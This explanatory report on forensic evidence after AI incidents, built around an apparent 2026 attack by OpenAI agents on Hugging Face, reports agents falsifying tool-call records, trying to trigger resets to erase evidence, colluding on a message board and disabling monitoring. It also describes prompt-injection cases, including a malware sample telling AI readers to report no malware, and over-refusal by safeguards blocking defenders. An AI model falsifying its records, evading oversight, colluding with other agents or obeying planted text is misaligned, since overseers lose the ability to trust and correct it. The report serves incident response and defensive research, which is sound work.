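METR now runs its public services on separate systems, so a mistake in one shouldn't expose internal data. This separation wouldn't help if someone copied a sensitive transcript to the public system by mistake, as happened with the database in May. Software should check which model produced each transcript and reject any that don't belong there.

Credentials should expire quickly, but expiry alone might not have stopped the March theft, because the attacker had a separate login to the server and could have collected each new key as it arrived. Assessors also need to keep keys off personal machines, which METR's revised policy addresses.

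A spending alert would have caught the theft much sooner. METR has added alerts where it can, but the developer has to provide a way to cap spending on a key. The developer could set the cap for each test, based on how much computing the assessor expects to use. An assessor that needs more could ask for it, and an unexpected request would be a warning sign.

Before each hacking test, someone should try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment. This takes a minute and might have exposed the mistake at Irregular. The developer and the assessor should also agree who will watch the run and who can stop it. If the assessor uses the model through the developer's connection, the developer could watch the run but would then see what the assessor was testing.

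Hurel and colleagues want developers to assess an evaluator's security before granting access, and they want contracts to require notice of any breach. A certificate is not enough for this assessment, since METR had one in February, a month before the theft. Developers should also ask what researchers run on their own servers.

The assessor should return or delete the material when it has finished. Suppose an owner has a 2% chance of losing an artifact in a year, and an assessor has a 10% chance. If both hold it all year and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%. If the assessor keeps it for only a month, the assessor's risk falls to about 0.9% and the combined risk to about 2.9%. Deletion has to include backups and any copies in the logs of AI tools the assessor used to read the material.

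## Can the preserved evidence be trusted?

Careful storage is no help if a record was already false or incomplete when somebody collected it.

Investigators have a settled routine for preserving evidence from an ordinary computer. They make an image of its disk, including the remains of deleted files, usually connecting the disk through a device that stops their own machine from writing to it. They hash both the disk and the image, and the two hashes should match. The image goes into restricted storage with a custody log, and analysts work on a second copy.

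Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the same routine works for the parts of an AI system that don't change. A developer can hash the weights and training data, sign the hashes to show who vouches for them, and record where the data came from. The rest is harder to preserve because it keeps changing or because nobody stored it.

### What an AI incident adds

In one hypothetical case, an AI financial assistant began steering clients towards a fraudulent product. To find out why it gave a client bad advice on a particular afternoon, investigators would need the exact model version and its settings, including how much randomness it used in choosing words. They would also need the firm's instructions to it, the documents it looked up and everything its tools returned.

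Some of this exists only for a moment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears, adapting an order that computer investigators already follow for memory and disks. In shortened form, with the most fleeting evidence first, it runs:

| Evidence | How investigators lose it | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's working state in the chips' memory | The next request may overwrite it | Install recording tools beforehand, since recovery afterwards is rarely possible |
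| The full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents | It disappears with the request unless the server logs it | Log it as the model receives it |
| Messages to and from the model's tools | They cross the network once | Capture the traffic as it happens |
| Logs of requests and answers | The operator never switched logging on | Switch it on, and export the logs with hashes and times |
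| Document stores and an agent's saved memory | People and agents keep changing them | Take dated snapshots |
| Weights and checkpoints | The developer replaces or deletes them | Hash, sign and store them |
| Training data and the training process | Outsiders seldom get access | Hash the data and record its origin |

Investigators should first collect the accessible evidence that will disappear soonest, even if longer-lasting evidence would tell them more. The model's weights and training data may explain the cause best and last longest, but the developer usually keeps them. A customer harmed by the model can get the short-lived evidence only if someone was already recording it.

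In the example, the firm takes a snapshot of its document store, exports its logs, and finds that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the bad advice. The developer, which has kept the weights and training data, traces the advice to poisoned training examples. The regulator has only transcripts and the name of the model version, and then learns that the developer has updated the model. It can test the new version, but it won't know whether the old one would have given the same answers.

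Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that links a model's behaviour to the version, settings, documents and software that produced it. Attestation would have to be in place before the incident, and the EU's AI Act doesn't define it. They describe their whole procedure as an initial framework that nobody has yet evaluated across a range of real investigations.

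Even a complete copy may behave differently when rerun, participants at a NIST workshop noted in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A replay that fails to repeat an attack therefore doesn't prove that the transcript is false. There is still little official guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November, lists evidence collection among the areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may extend its log management guide to cover forensic evidence.

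### False and missing entries in the Hugging Face records

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts from the July attack, and OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted them. In at least 96, or roughly 7%, the agent had falsified the transcript's record of one or more tool calls.

The agents wrongly believed that the program marking their work would read their transcripts. The investigators found no sign in the agents' stated reasoning that they were trying to deceive people. All the falsified entries they found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents also seemed uninterested in falsifying their recorded reasoning, where one noted that a test output wasn't real. Investigators can therefore check an agent's actions against its reasoning, at least until agents learn to falsify both.

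The 7% figure is probably too low. The team relied on an AI model to search for falsified entries, and it missed at least one known case, by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful falsification would also be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues think they would have seen some intermediate cases if agents had managed to hide their work completely, which is reasonable but not proof.

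Most transcripts also lacked small parts of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' environments wiped recent entries. An unknown share of transcripts seems to end early. Some agents deliberately tried to cause resets to remove evidence. The team had not seen any succeed by 13 July, but a successful attempt might have erased its own traces.

The team had to estimate the times of individual actions, typically to within about 12 seconds. That sounds precise, but Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attacker actions over roughly two and a half days:

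- 2.5 days × 86,400 seconds = 216,000 seconds
- 216,000 seconds ÷ 17,000 actions = about 13 seconds per action.

An error of 12 seconds is about as long as the average gap between actions. An investigator who matched an entry in an agent's transcript to one in Hugging Face's log by time alone would often find several possible matches.

Agents could probably have deleted or edited messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July at the latest they had administrator rights on the computers that ran it. The investigators searched the transcripts they had and found agents trying to do this, but none succeeding. They considered material changes unlikely but couldn't rule them out, because they had no transcripts from the days when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

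### What 100 messages can and can't show

In their last check for completeness, the team randomly chose 100 messages from the board and found the actions that had posted 93 of them. Six others seemed to come from agents in their set, which suggests that the team had the right transcripts but that some had gaps. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be from 86% to 97%.

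The sample came from the copy made on 20 July, so it couldn't include messages that an agent had deleted before then. To look for deletions, an investigator could start from the posts recorded in the transcripts and check whether each one is still on the board. That would miss a deleted message only if the action that posted it was also missing from the transcript.

The test also does not cover messages sent by other routes. OpenAI estimated that this part of the Artifactory server held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory, but agents also exchanged files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets.

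A random sample of 100 messages can easily miss a single important agent. Suppose one agent sent 200 of the board's 63,000 messages and its transcript is missing. The chance that the sample includes at least one of its messages is 1 − (1 − 200/63,000)^100, or about 27%. The sample is good evidence that no large part of the transcripts is missing, but the transcript of an agent with an unusual role could still be missing.

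Finding the action that posted a message doesn't show that the rest of the transcript is true. An agent could have posted a real message and falsified the next entry.

### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

A hash can't reveal changes made before someone computed it. If an agent had deleted a message on 19 July, a hash of the copy OpenAI made the next day would still match every time anyone checked it.

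A logging system can make earlier tampering visible by linking each entry to the one before:

- Hash 1 = the hash of entry 1
- Hash 2 = the hash of (hash 1 + entry 2)
- Hash 3 = the hash of (hash 2 + entry 3).

If someone changes entry 2, neither hash 2 nor hash 3 will match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the system should send the latest hash every minute to a machine that the agents can't reach. The intruder could then rewrite only the last minute of entries undetected. The system should also send the entries, since a hash can reveal a change but can't restore the original entry.

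If OpenAI had copied each action, with the time, to separate storage as it happened, a reset couldn't have erased the copy. This would have helped with several of the gaps in July. Some agents realised that they could edit the logs inside their own environments but that these weren't the authoritative record, and some deleted entries anyway. Keeping the authoritative copy elsewhere evidently helps, provided that agents don't later break into that storage.

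AI agents may well try to tamper with the evidence. California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Linked hashes don't help if an entry was false from the start, so they would have preserved the agents' falsified tool calls exactly as written. To catch those, an investigator needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the network equipment its traffic passes through or the computer it contacted. Two independent records that match are much harder to fake than one. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers' access on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with that date.

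An executive of the security company Mitiga makes a similar point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs from the system it acted on. His company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the advice fits what happened in July.

He also wants companies to keep those logs longer. By his account, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. A victim that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to check in any of these cases, and keeping them for 90 days would not have been long enough in the Google case.

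### Locking up the model without losing it

Wijk and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying of its internal research model, "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access." This is a sensible first response because nobody can run the encrypted file without the key.

OpenAI could have deleted the model, which would have removed the risk permanently but made it impossible to test why the model attacked. Encryption keeps such tests possible, but only while someone has the key and is willing to use it. A model that nobody is ever allowed to run is safe, but it is little more useful for investigating its behaviour than a deleted one.

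OpenAI's one-sentence statement doesn't cover who holds the keys, how long the restriction lasts or who can approve an experiment. A sound quarantine would have written rules for all three.

Splitting the encryption key between a custodian and a court would stop OpenAI from opening the model alone, but losing either part would make the model permanently inaccessible. If the key had three parts, any two of which could open the file, one part could be lost safely, and OpenAI could hold the third part without being able to block the other two holders. Any two holders could also open it against the third's wishes, so the file should stay on hardware that needs separate permission to use. A second encrypted copy in another building would protect the evidence against a failed disk.

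The weights alone aren't enough to reproduce what happened, so the quarantine should also cover the model's settings, its instructions and tools, the software that ran it, and earlier checkpoints that could show when the behaviour appeared. Investigators should record a hash of each item before encrypting it.

Anyone who wants to run the model should state the question, the number of runs and the conditions. A security specialist and someone responsible for the investigation should both have to approve the run. Some requests, such as comparing hashes, won't require running the model.

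The quarantine should last until the investigations, lawsuits and appeals have finished, with a review every year or so. The people who approve experiments should also have to approve deletion. Otherwise a developer could refuse every experiment, wait for interest to fade and then delete the model as part of a routine clear-out.

Sealing the model off for safety may change its behaviour, because it would have no one to attack or join. In July it could reach the internet and hundreds of other agents. Investigators could supply recorded messages and simulated websites, but the model might recognise that they were fake. Such an experiment could show that certain messages made an attack more likely, but not exactly what the model would have done on 11 July.

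### What developers have to keep

No law that applied to the July attack clearly required OpenAI to keep the model. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. Unless another duty applied, a developer could report on time and then delete the checkpoint involved. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but an auditor who arrives months later can examine only what the developer kept.

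The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to record events automatically and keep the logs. Those duties fit the July case poorly, because the Act generally doesn't cover AI systems that a company is still researching or testing before release. GovAI's proposal to specify what developers must preserve would help close this gap.

The US government's most detailed answer is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. It sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies call these "super intelligence" agents, using the Trump administration's term for AI. They tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They also recommend sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway and watching for channels it could use to copy model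 weights. The gateway would also create the second record that investigators need.

The fifth practice covers evidence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should preserve:

- model weights and intermediate checkpoints
- the environments in which the agents ran, with logs of network activity
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected
- timestamped logs that resist tampering and are detailed enough to reconstruct what agents did and how they reasoned.

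This closely matches the gaps in the July evidence. Rejected actions are worth keeping because they can show what an agent tried before it found something that worked. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that companies need to preserve weights and environments only as far as the investigation requires. That avoids storing large numbers of old checkpoints, but the company under investigation decides what is required.

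The agencies also want people to verify the key facts, and models from a different family to check the analysis. The METR and Redwood team didn't have the second safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of their reading, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The team saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that a company discards after each task. Discarding the machines stops agents from leaving messages or tools for later agents, but it also destroys any evidence left on them. A company that adopts this practice needs to copy the logs off each machine before discarding it, and be able to halt disposal as soon as it suspects an incident.

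### Preserving evidence for the courts

Lawsuits can create a duty to preserve evidence even where safety laws don't. In California, courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence after it could reasonably foresee a lawsuit. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it can't foresee one now.

A group of at least 16 states, led by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, according to the news site Forkast. The demand covers unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures. The states warned Sam Altman that failing to preserve documents could lead to sanctions. They are possible opponents in court, so OpenAI could dispute the scope of their letter, but it could not later claim that it was never asked to preserve the records.

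California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the state's demands, including court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Neither that article nor the Associated Press report mentions an order to preserve evidence, and no court had ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office.

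The state will need different evidence for different claims. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Internal messages and the test system's configuration would probably be more useful than the weights for assessing that claim. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them. The transcripts, including the falsified ones, are the most important evidence for that claim, and an expert might ask to run the model.

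If the state seeks a preservation order, the order should name specific items. An order to keep "all relevant records" might leave OpenAI's engineers to decide whether an old checkpoint is relevant. A better order would list the model, the checkpoints and the July test environment, and require OpenAI to suspend automatic deletion of the related logs.

Companies also have to reconcile such orders with their ordinary deletion schedules and privacy duties, and the National Law Review article advises doing so before an incident. It also suggests that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to protect the findings under legal privilege, which lets a client keep certain communications with lawyers confidential. Privilege may keep a lawyer's analysis out of court, but giving an existing log to a lawyer doesn't by itself make the log confidential.

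## Jailbreak payloads and transcripts: text that affects the AI reading it

Attack logs and agent transcripts are often too long for people to read, so investigators give them to AI models, and the text can then distort the analysis. A model may refuse to read an attack log because the log looks like a request for help with an attack. It may also follow an instruction planted in the text, or repeat the writer's view of events as a finding.

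Jailbreak payloads also travel more easily than malware. Mail scanners look for malicious programs and links, so they may miss a payload that contains only ordinary sentences. If a responder pastes one into an email, the recipient's AI assistant may read it while summarizing the message, without anyone opening an attachment. Any AI tool that searches support tickets may also read a payload pasted into a ticket.

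In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks demonstrated this with Jira Service Management, a widely used ticketing system. Its researchers posed as an outsider and filed a support ticket that contained instructions for an AI model. When a support worker asked an AI assistant to handle the ticket, the assistant followed the instructions and copied internal information to where the outsider could read it. A responder who files a captured payload as evidence could accidentally cause the same kind of leak.

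### When safeguards block the investigator

The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried in July wouldn't analyse its attack log. According to Hugging Face, the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face's post doesn't name them.

Hugging Face's analysis agents instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this work took hours with AI, when it would usually take days. The attackers had also split up and encrypted many of their payloads. Hugging Face says in the technical timeline quoted by Schneier on Security that open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, helped it decipher most of them.

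The METR and Redwood team had the same trouble using OpenAI's own model in OpenAI's offices. The safeguard classifiers for hacking-related requests initially interfered, so OpenAI let the team use GPT-5.6 Sol without them, which Wijk and colleagues call "crucial for our work". For some of the analysis, OpenAI also supplied a version with its other guardrails removed. An investigator whom OpenAI hadn't invited would have had neither version.

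Explaining the purpose of a request may not help either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models were more likely to refuse prompts that contained words such as "exploit" and "payload", and also prompts that stated the user was authorised. The prompts come from a single competition, so professional responders may get different results.

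Developers have reason to distrust such statements. In recent breaches, attackers tricked models into helping by presenting their work as defence, as CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported on 22 July. A model that helped everyone who claimed to be a defender would also help those attackers.

### Local models, verified defenders and proof of origin

Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and test a capable model before an incident and have it ready to run locally. No provider can then block the work, and the evidence stays under the organisation's control. In July, running a model locally kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, on Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face adds that it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

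In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) recommends that security teams also record how often their models refuse legitimate work. A team that does this can see before an emergency which tasks need a fallback. He believes the change of model delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's post doesn't mention a delay, though the blocked requests must have taken some time.

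Bianco also points out that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations lack its staff and experience. Hardware is another obstacle. When a reader of Hugging Face's post asked whether a smaller organisation could manage without an expensive server, another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers would run GLM-5.2. A hospital should test that claim before relying on it.

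OpenAI's remedy is to check who the defenders are and give them a model that refuses less. OpenAI began this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and later added further levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels as they stood in May:

| Access | Intended use | Example of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.5 | General work | Declines to write a working exploit for a published flaw, but may offer to write a scanner that looks for it |
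| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Most defensive work, including malware analysis | Writes the exploit for testing a repair, but declines to run it against a live target |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks on a client's systems, to test them | Runs the exploit against the target |

Members need login protection that resists phishing, because an attacker who stole a member's account would also get the more permissive model. OpenAI says its safeguards still block activity such as stealing credentials or breaking into other people's systems, even for users with trusted access.

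OpenAI said on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had cut the attackers off, that it had brought Hugging Face into the programme, so the access could help only with later work. Responders should apply before they need access, because the middle of an attack is a poor time to prove their identity.

Verified access also gives the provider a copy of the evidence. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models in July, it would have sent logs of the attack to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner, but a victim may not want to show its evidence to a company it could later sue.

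OpenMined is a non-profit that develops ways to use private data without handing it over. Under the proposal in its *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, Hugging Face would send the provider the logs with verifiable evidence that they came from its own systems, that an authorised security team was asking, and that the purpose was incident response. The provider could then relax particular safeguards for that analysis without giving the team general permission.

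OpenMined reports no trial of this on attack logs, and proving where the logs came from would not show what the requester intends. A criminal could attack his own server, obtain genuine logs and ask a model to explain why the exploit failed. The provider would still have to limit the exception to tasks such as building a timeline, and refuse requests to improve the exploit. OpenMined is also looking for partners to develop its technology, so it has a stake in the proposal.

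CNA's report shows wide disagreement about loosening the safeguards. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants every defender to have powerful models without restrictions. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the financial firm Robert W. Baird, thinks developers should control who gets which abilities and keep the safeguards for everyone else. Incident responders can use both approaches. Verified access suits evidence the victim is willing to share, while a local model is better for logs full of live passwords.

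### Text that changes the model's answer

Even when a model reads the evidence without refusing, its account may be misleading. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading and found that it would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change an innocent description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the write-up might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and the agent that proposed it might have believed that the repository's owner had too.

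The team worried that the anecdotes in their report might make the attacking agents look more honest or better organised than they were. They didn't count how often the problem occurred.

This could have happened without anyone planting text in the transcript, because a model that summarises a first-person account may keep the narrator's point of view. An investigator could test that explanation by giving one copy of the model the whole transcript and another only the list of actions. If the second copy judged the agent more harshly, the agent's recorded reasoning probably made the first copy more lenient.

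The transcripts also contained messages that agents had written to recruit and pressure each other. Wijk and colleagues thought that reading these messages might make their analysis agents more likely to collude. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Some of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team also used for analysis, so the model had already acted on similar messages.

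Malware authors have tried to influence the AI models that analyze their code. Check Point Research found an early example in a sample that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained an instruction for any AI model reading the code to drop its other instructions and report no malware. The attempt failed against both Check Point's own model and GPT-4.1, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and the researchers thought the message was poorly written.

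Other attempts to plant text have worked better. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites experiments by Crawford and colleagues, who hid instructions in programs and gave them to an AI agent that could use Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool. They also tested a filter for detecting the hidden text. It found all 20 attacks when the text appeared in a plain list of the program's words and phrases, but only 15 of 24 when the text was inside reconstructed code. After the researchers adapted the attacks to the filter, the attacks evaded it in 13 of 20 cases.

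Planted text can also corrupt the documents that a compliance official reads. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that draft industrial paperwork, such as customs forms and chemical hazard classifications, from source documents. Text planted in the source documents succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). The success rate ranged from 59% for customs classification to 70.4% for quality inspections and product descriptions.

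The aim of the planted text mattered more. Attempts to make the model falsify information had the highest success rate in every task, from 74% for purchasing documents to 97% for maintenance predictions. These figures are worrying for investigators because a false statement in a summary is harder to notice than a broken file or a strange command. However, the experiments used ordinary business documents, so they don't show how often planted text would fool a model reading an incident log.

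### Sending a jailbreak to the developer

Someone who finds a jailbreak payload usually wants the developer to have the exact text. The leading AI companies share jailbreaks with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, but an outsider needs another route, such as a bounty programme, in which a developer pays people to find and report flaws.

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a new version of its safeguards. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer many different forbidden questions. Anthropic ran the programme through HackerOne, a company that handles flaw reports for many software makers. Two months later OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions with a single jailbreak. OpenAI required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the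 model's answers and anything they found.

Such an agreement keeps the payload out of public view but also prevents the finder from warning another developer whose model may have the same weakness. OpenAI could warn that developer instead, and a finder who wants to be sure of that should ask before signing.

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system closer to the one for reporting software flaws. Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws in AI systems, developers would promise not to punish research done in good faith, and a coordinating centre would pass each report to all the developers the flaw might affect. The centre would have to store a large collection of working payloads, so it would need the same protection as a malware laboratory.

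Some researchers already apply an embargo. On 30 August 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT recite parts of its training data. They published on 28 November, 90 days later, which gave OpenAI time to respond. Because the date was fixed, the company couldn't keep the problem secret indefinitely.

A fix for one model doesn't make the text safe to publish, because the same text may work on another. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues built attack texts using freely available models, then tried the texts on commercial ones. They worked against Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of cases, but against Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%. These models are now old, but the gap shows why a developer can't judge a text's danger by testing only its own model.

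The case for still withholding a payload depends on who could use it and against whom. Bianco notes that people can remove the safety training from an open-weight model, so a jailbreak gives the model's owner little they couldn't already get. Text that hijacks somebody else's AI assistant is more dangerous, even if the assistant runs on an open-weight model, because the attacker can then reach that person's data.

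If a developer keeps a payload secret, outside researchers can't check whether its fix works, and secrecy achieves little once attackers have posted the text on public forums. The developer could publish a description when the fix is ready, give the exact text to other developers and to researchers who agree to protect it, and set a date to reconsider withholding it from the public. By that date, the developer should have tested the payload on other current models, since its own fix doesn't show that they are safe.

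### A worked procedure for dangerous text

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort patients' emails. One message contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards a patient's test results to an outside address. The hospital's incident responder wants to send the message to the assistant's developer without an AI system there following the instructions too.

She first turns off every automatic AI feature that can read the mailbox or the case folder, including summaries, search assistants and tools that draft replies. In the ticket, she records a case number, a hash of the message and a plain description, but not the message itself. The Jira demonstration supports this step, since the assistant there could follow the instructions only because it read the ticket.

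Next she exports the complete message as a file and computes its hash. Copying the visible words into a new document could lose hidden text or formatting that the attack relied on. She also records the assistant's version, settings and instructions, and what it did after reading the message. If the developer can't reproduce the failure, this record may explain why.

She then puts the file in an encrypted archive, as she would with malware, so that programs without the password can't read the text. She avoids the usual malware password, "infected", because scanners have tried it automatically and an AI agent that can open files may have learned the convention from its training data. The concern about agents is an inference, not an experimental result. She chooses a long random password instead and gives it to the developer by phone.

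Her covering email includes a warning: "This archive contains text written to influence AI systems. A person should open it. Do not give it to an AI assistant." The warning is for people, and she doesn't rely on a model to obey it. It may prevent a careless mistake by a colleague, though no one has measured how often such labels work. She also avoids quoting the payload to explain the problem, because the recipient's AI assistant will probably read the email.

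An analyst at the developer opens the archive on a machine without AI assistants. She can read a single email herself. If she also has thousands of log entries to examine, she can use a reading model, an AI model that only receives and returns text. It has no tools, so it can't send email, run commands, open other files or save anything to a memory that later sessions will use.

The evidence for removing tools is fairly strong. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that 17 of 18 models ran a malicious command when the user directly told them to. Having a tool seemed to be enough for the models to use it when instructed. This figure doesn't measure how often models obey text planted in evidence, but a model without a command tool can't run a command in either case.

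The reading model should also work alone. *When Binaries Talk Back* cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which planted text got GPT-4o to run code in 2–4% of attempts when it worked as a single agent, and in 72–80% when several agents divided up the work. If the reading model's summary goes straight to another agent that has tools, the summary may carry the planted instruction with it. A person should read the summary before anyone passes it on.

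The analyst can put a filter in front of the reading model, but Crawford's results show that she shouldn't depend on it. Most defences of this kind work outside the model, according to *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026). They either screen the text before the model reads it or compare the model's answer with the expected one. Comparing answers works better if she asks narrow questions. Ordinary search software can check the answer to "List every outside address in these entries, with line numbers", whereas "Was this agent acting in good faith?" may lead the model to repeat the agent's excuses.

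A model without tools can still give a false answer, so people have to check its work. For every conclusion that matters, someone should read the original passage and enough of the surrounding text to understand it. They should also check a random sample of the passages the model labeled harmless, because a summary won't include what the model missed.

Suppose the model calls 500 passages harmless. The analyst checks 50 at random and finds no mistakes. A common rule of thumb for the highest plausible error rate is:

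- 3 ÷ 50 passages = 6%
- 6% × 500 passages = 30.

As many as 30 dangerous passages could therefore remain. Checking 150 would reduce the plausible error rate to 2%, or about ten passages. These figures hold only if the analyst recognises the dangerous passages she reads, which isn't certain. The METR and Redwood team found their agents' notes hard to interpret without much context. Their analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages, and the team took some time to notice that one agent had left a lot of data out of a chart and another had invented differences between two datasets.

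A second model, preferably from a different developer, can look for the first one's mistakes. OpenMined warns that independently built models can share weaknesses, and that one model's output can manipulate another. The second model should therefore read the original text without seeing the first one's conclusions. Agreement between them is useful, but it doesn't replace the human check.

Finally, the analyst adds a marker string to her report and to any decrypted working copies. The marker is a long random sequence of characters that AI developers can search for in order to exclude files containing it from training data. She puts it in a separate header or covering page so that the original message stays unchanged.

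Training on such material can affect a model. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved like a deceptive AI character from published research transcripts that had entered its training data. Marker strings are an unreliable way to keep text out of training data, because they work only if every developer looks for them and nobody removes them when copying the text. BIG-bench, a public set of tests for language models, carried such a string, yet OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of it had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. The analyst should still add one, since it takes almost no effort, but should also keep the payload off the public internet.
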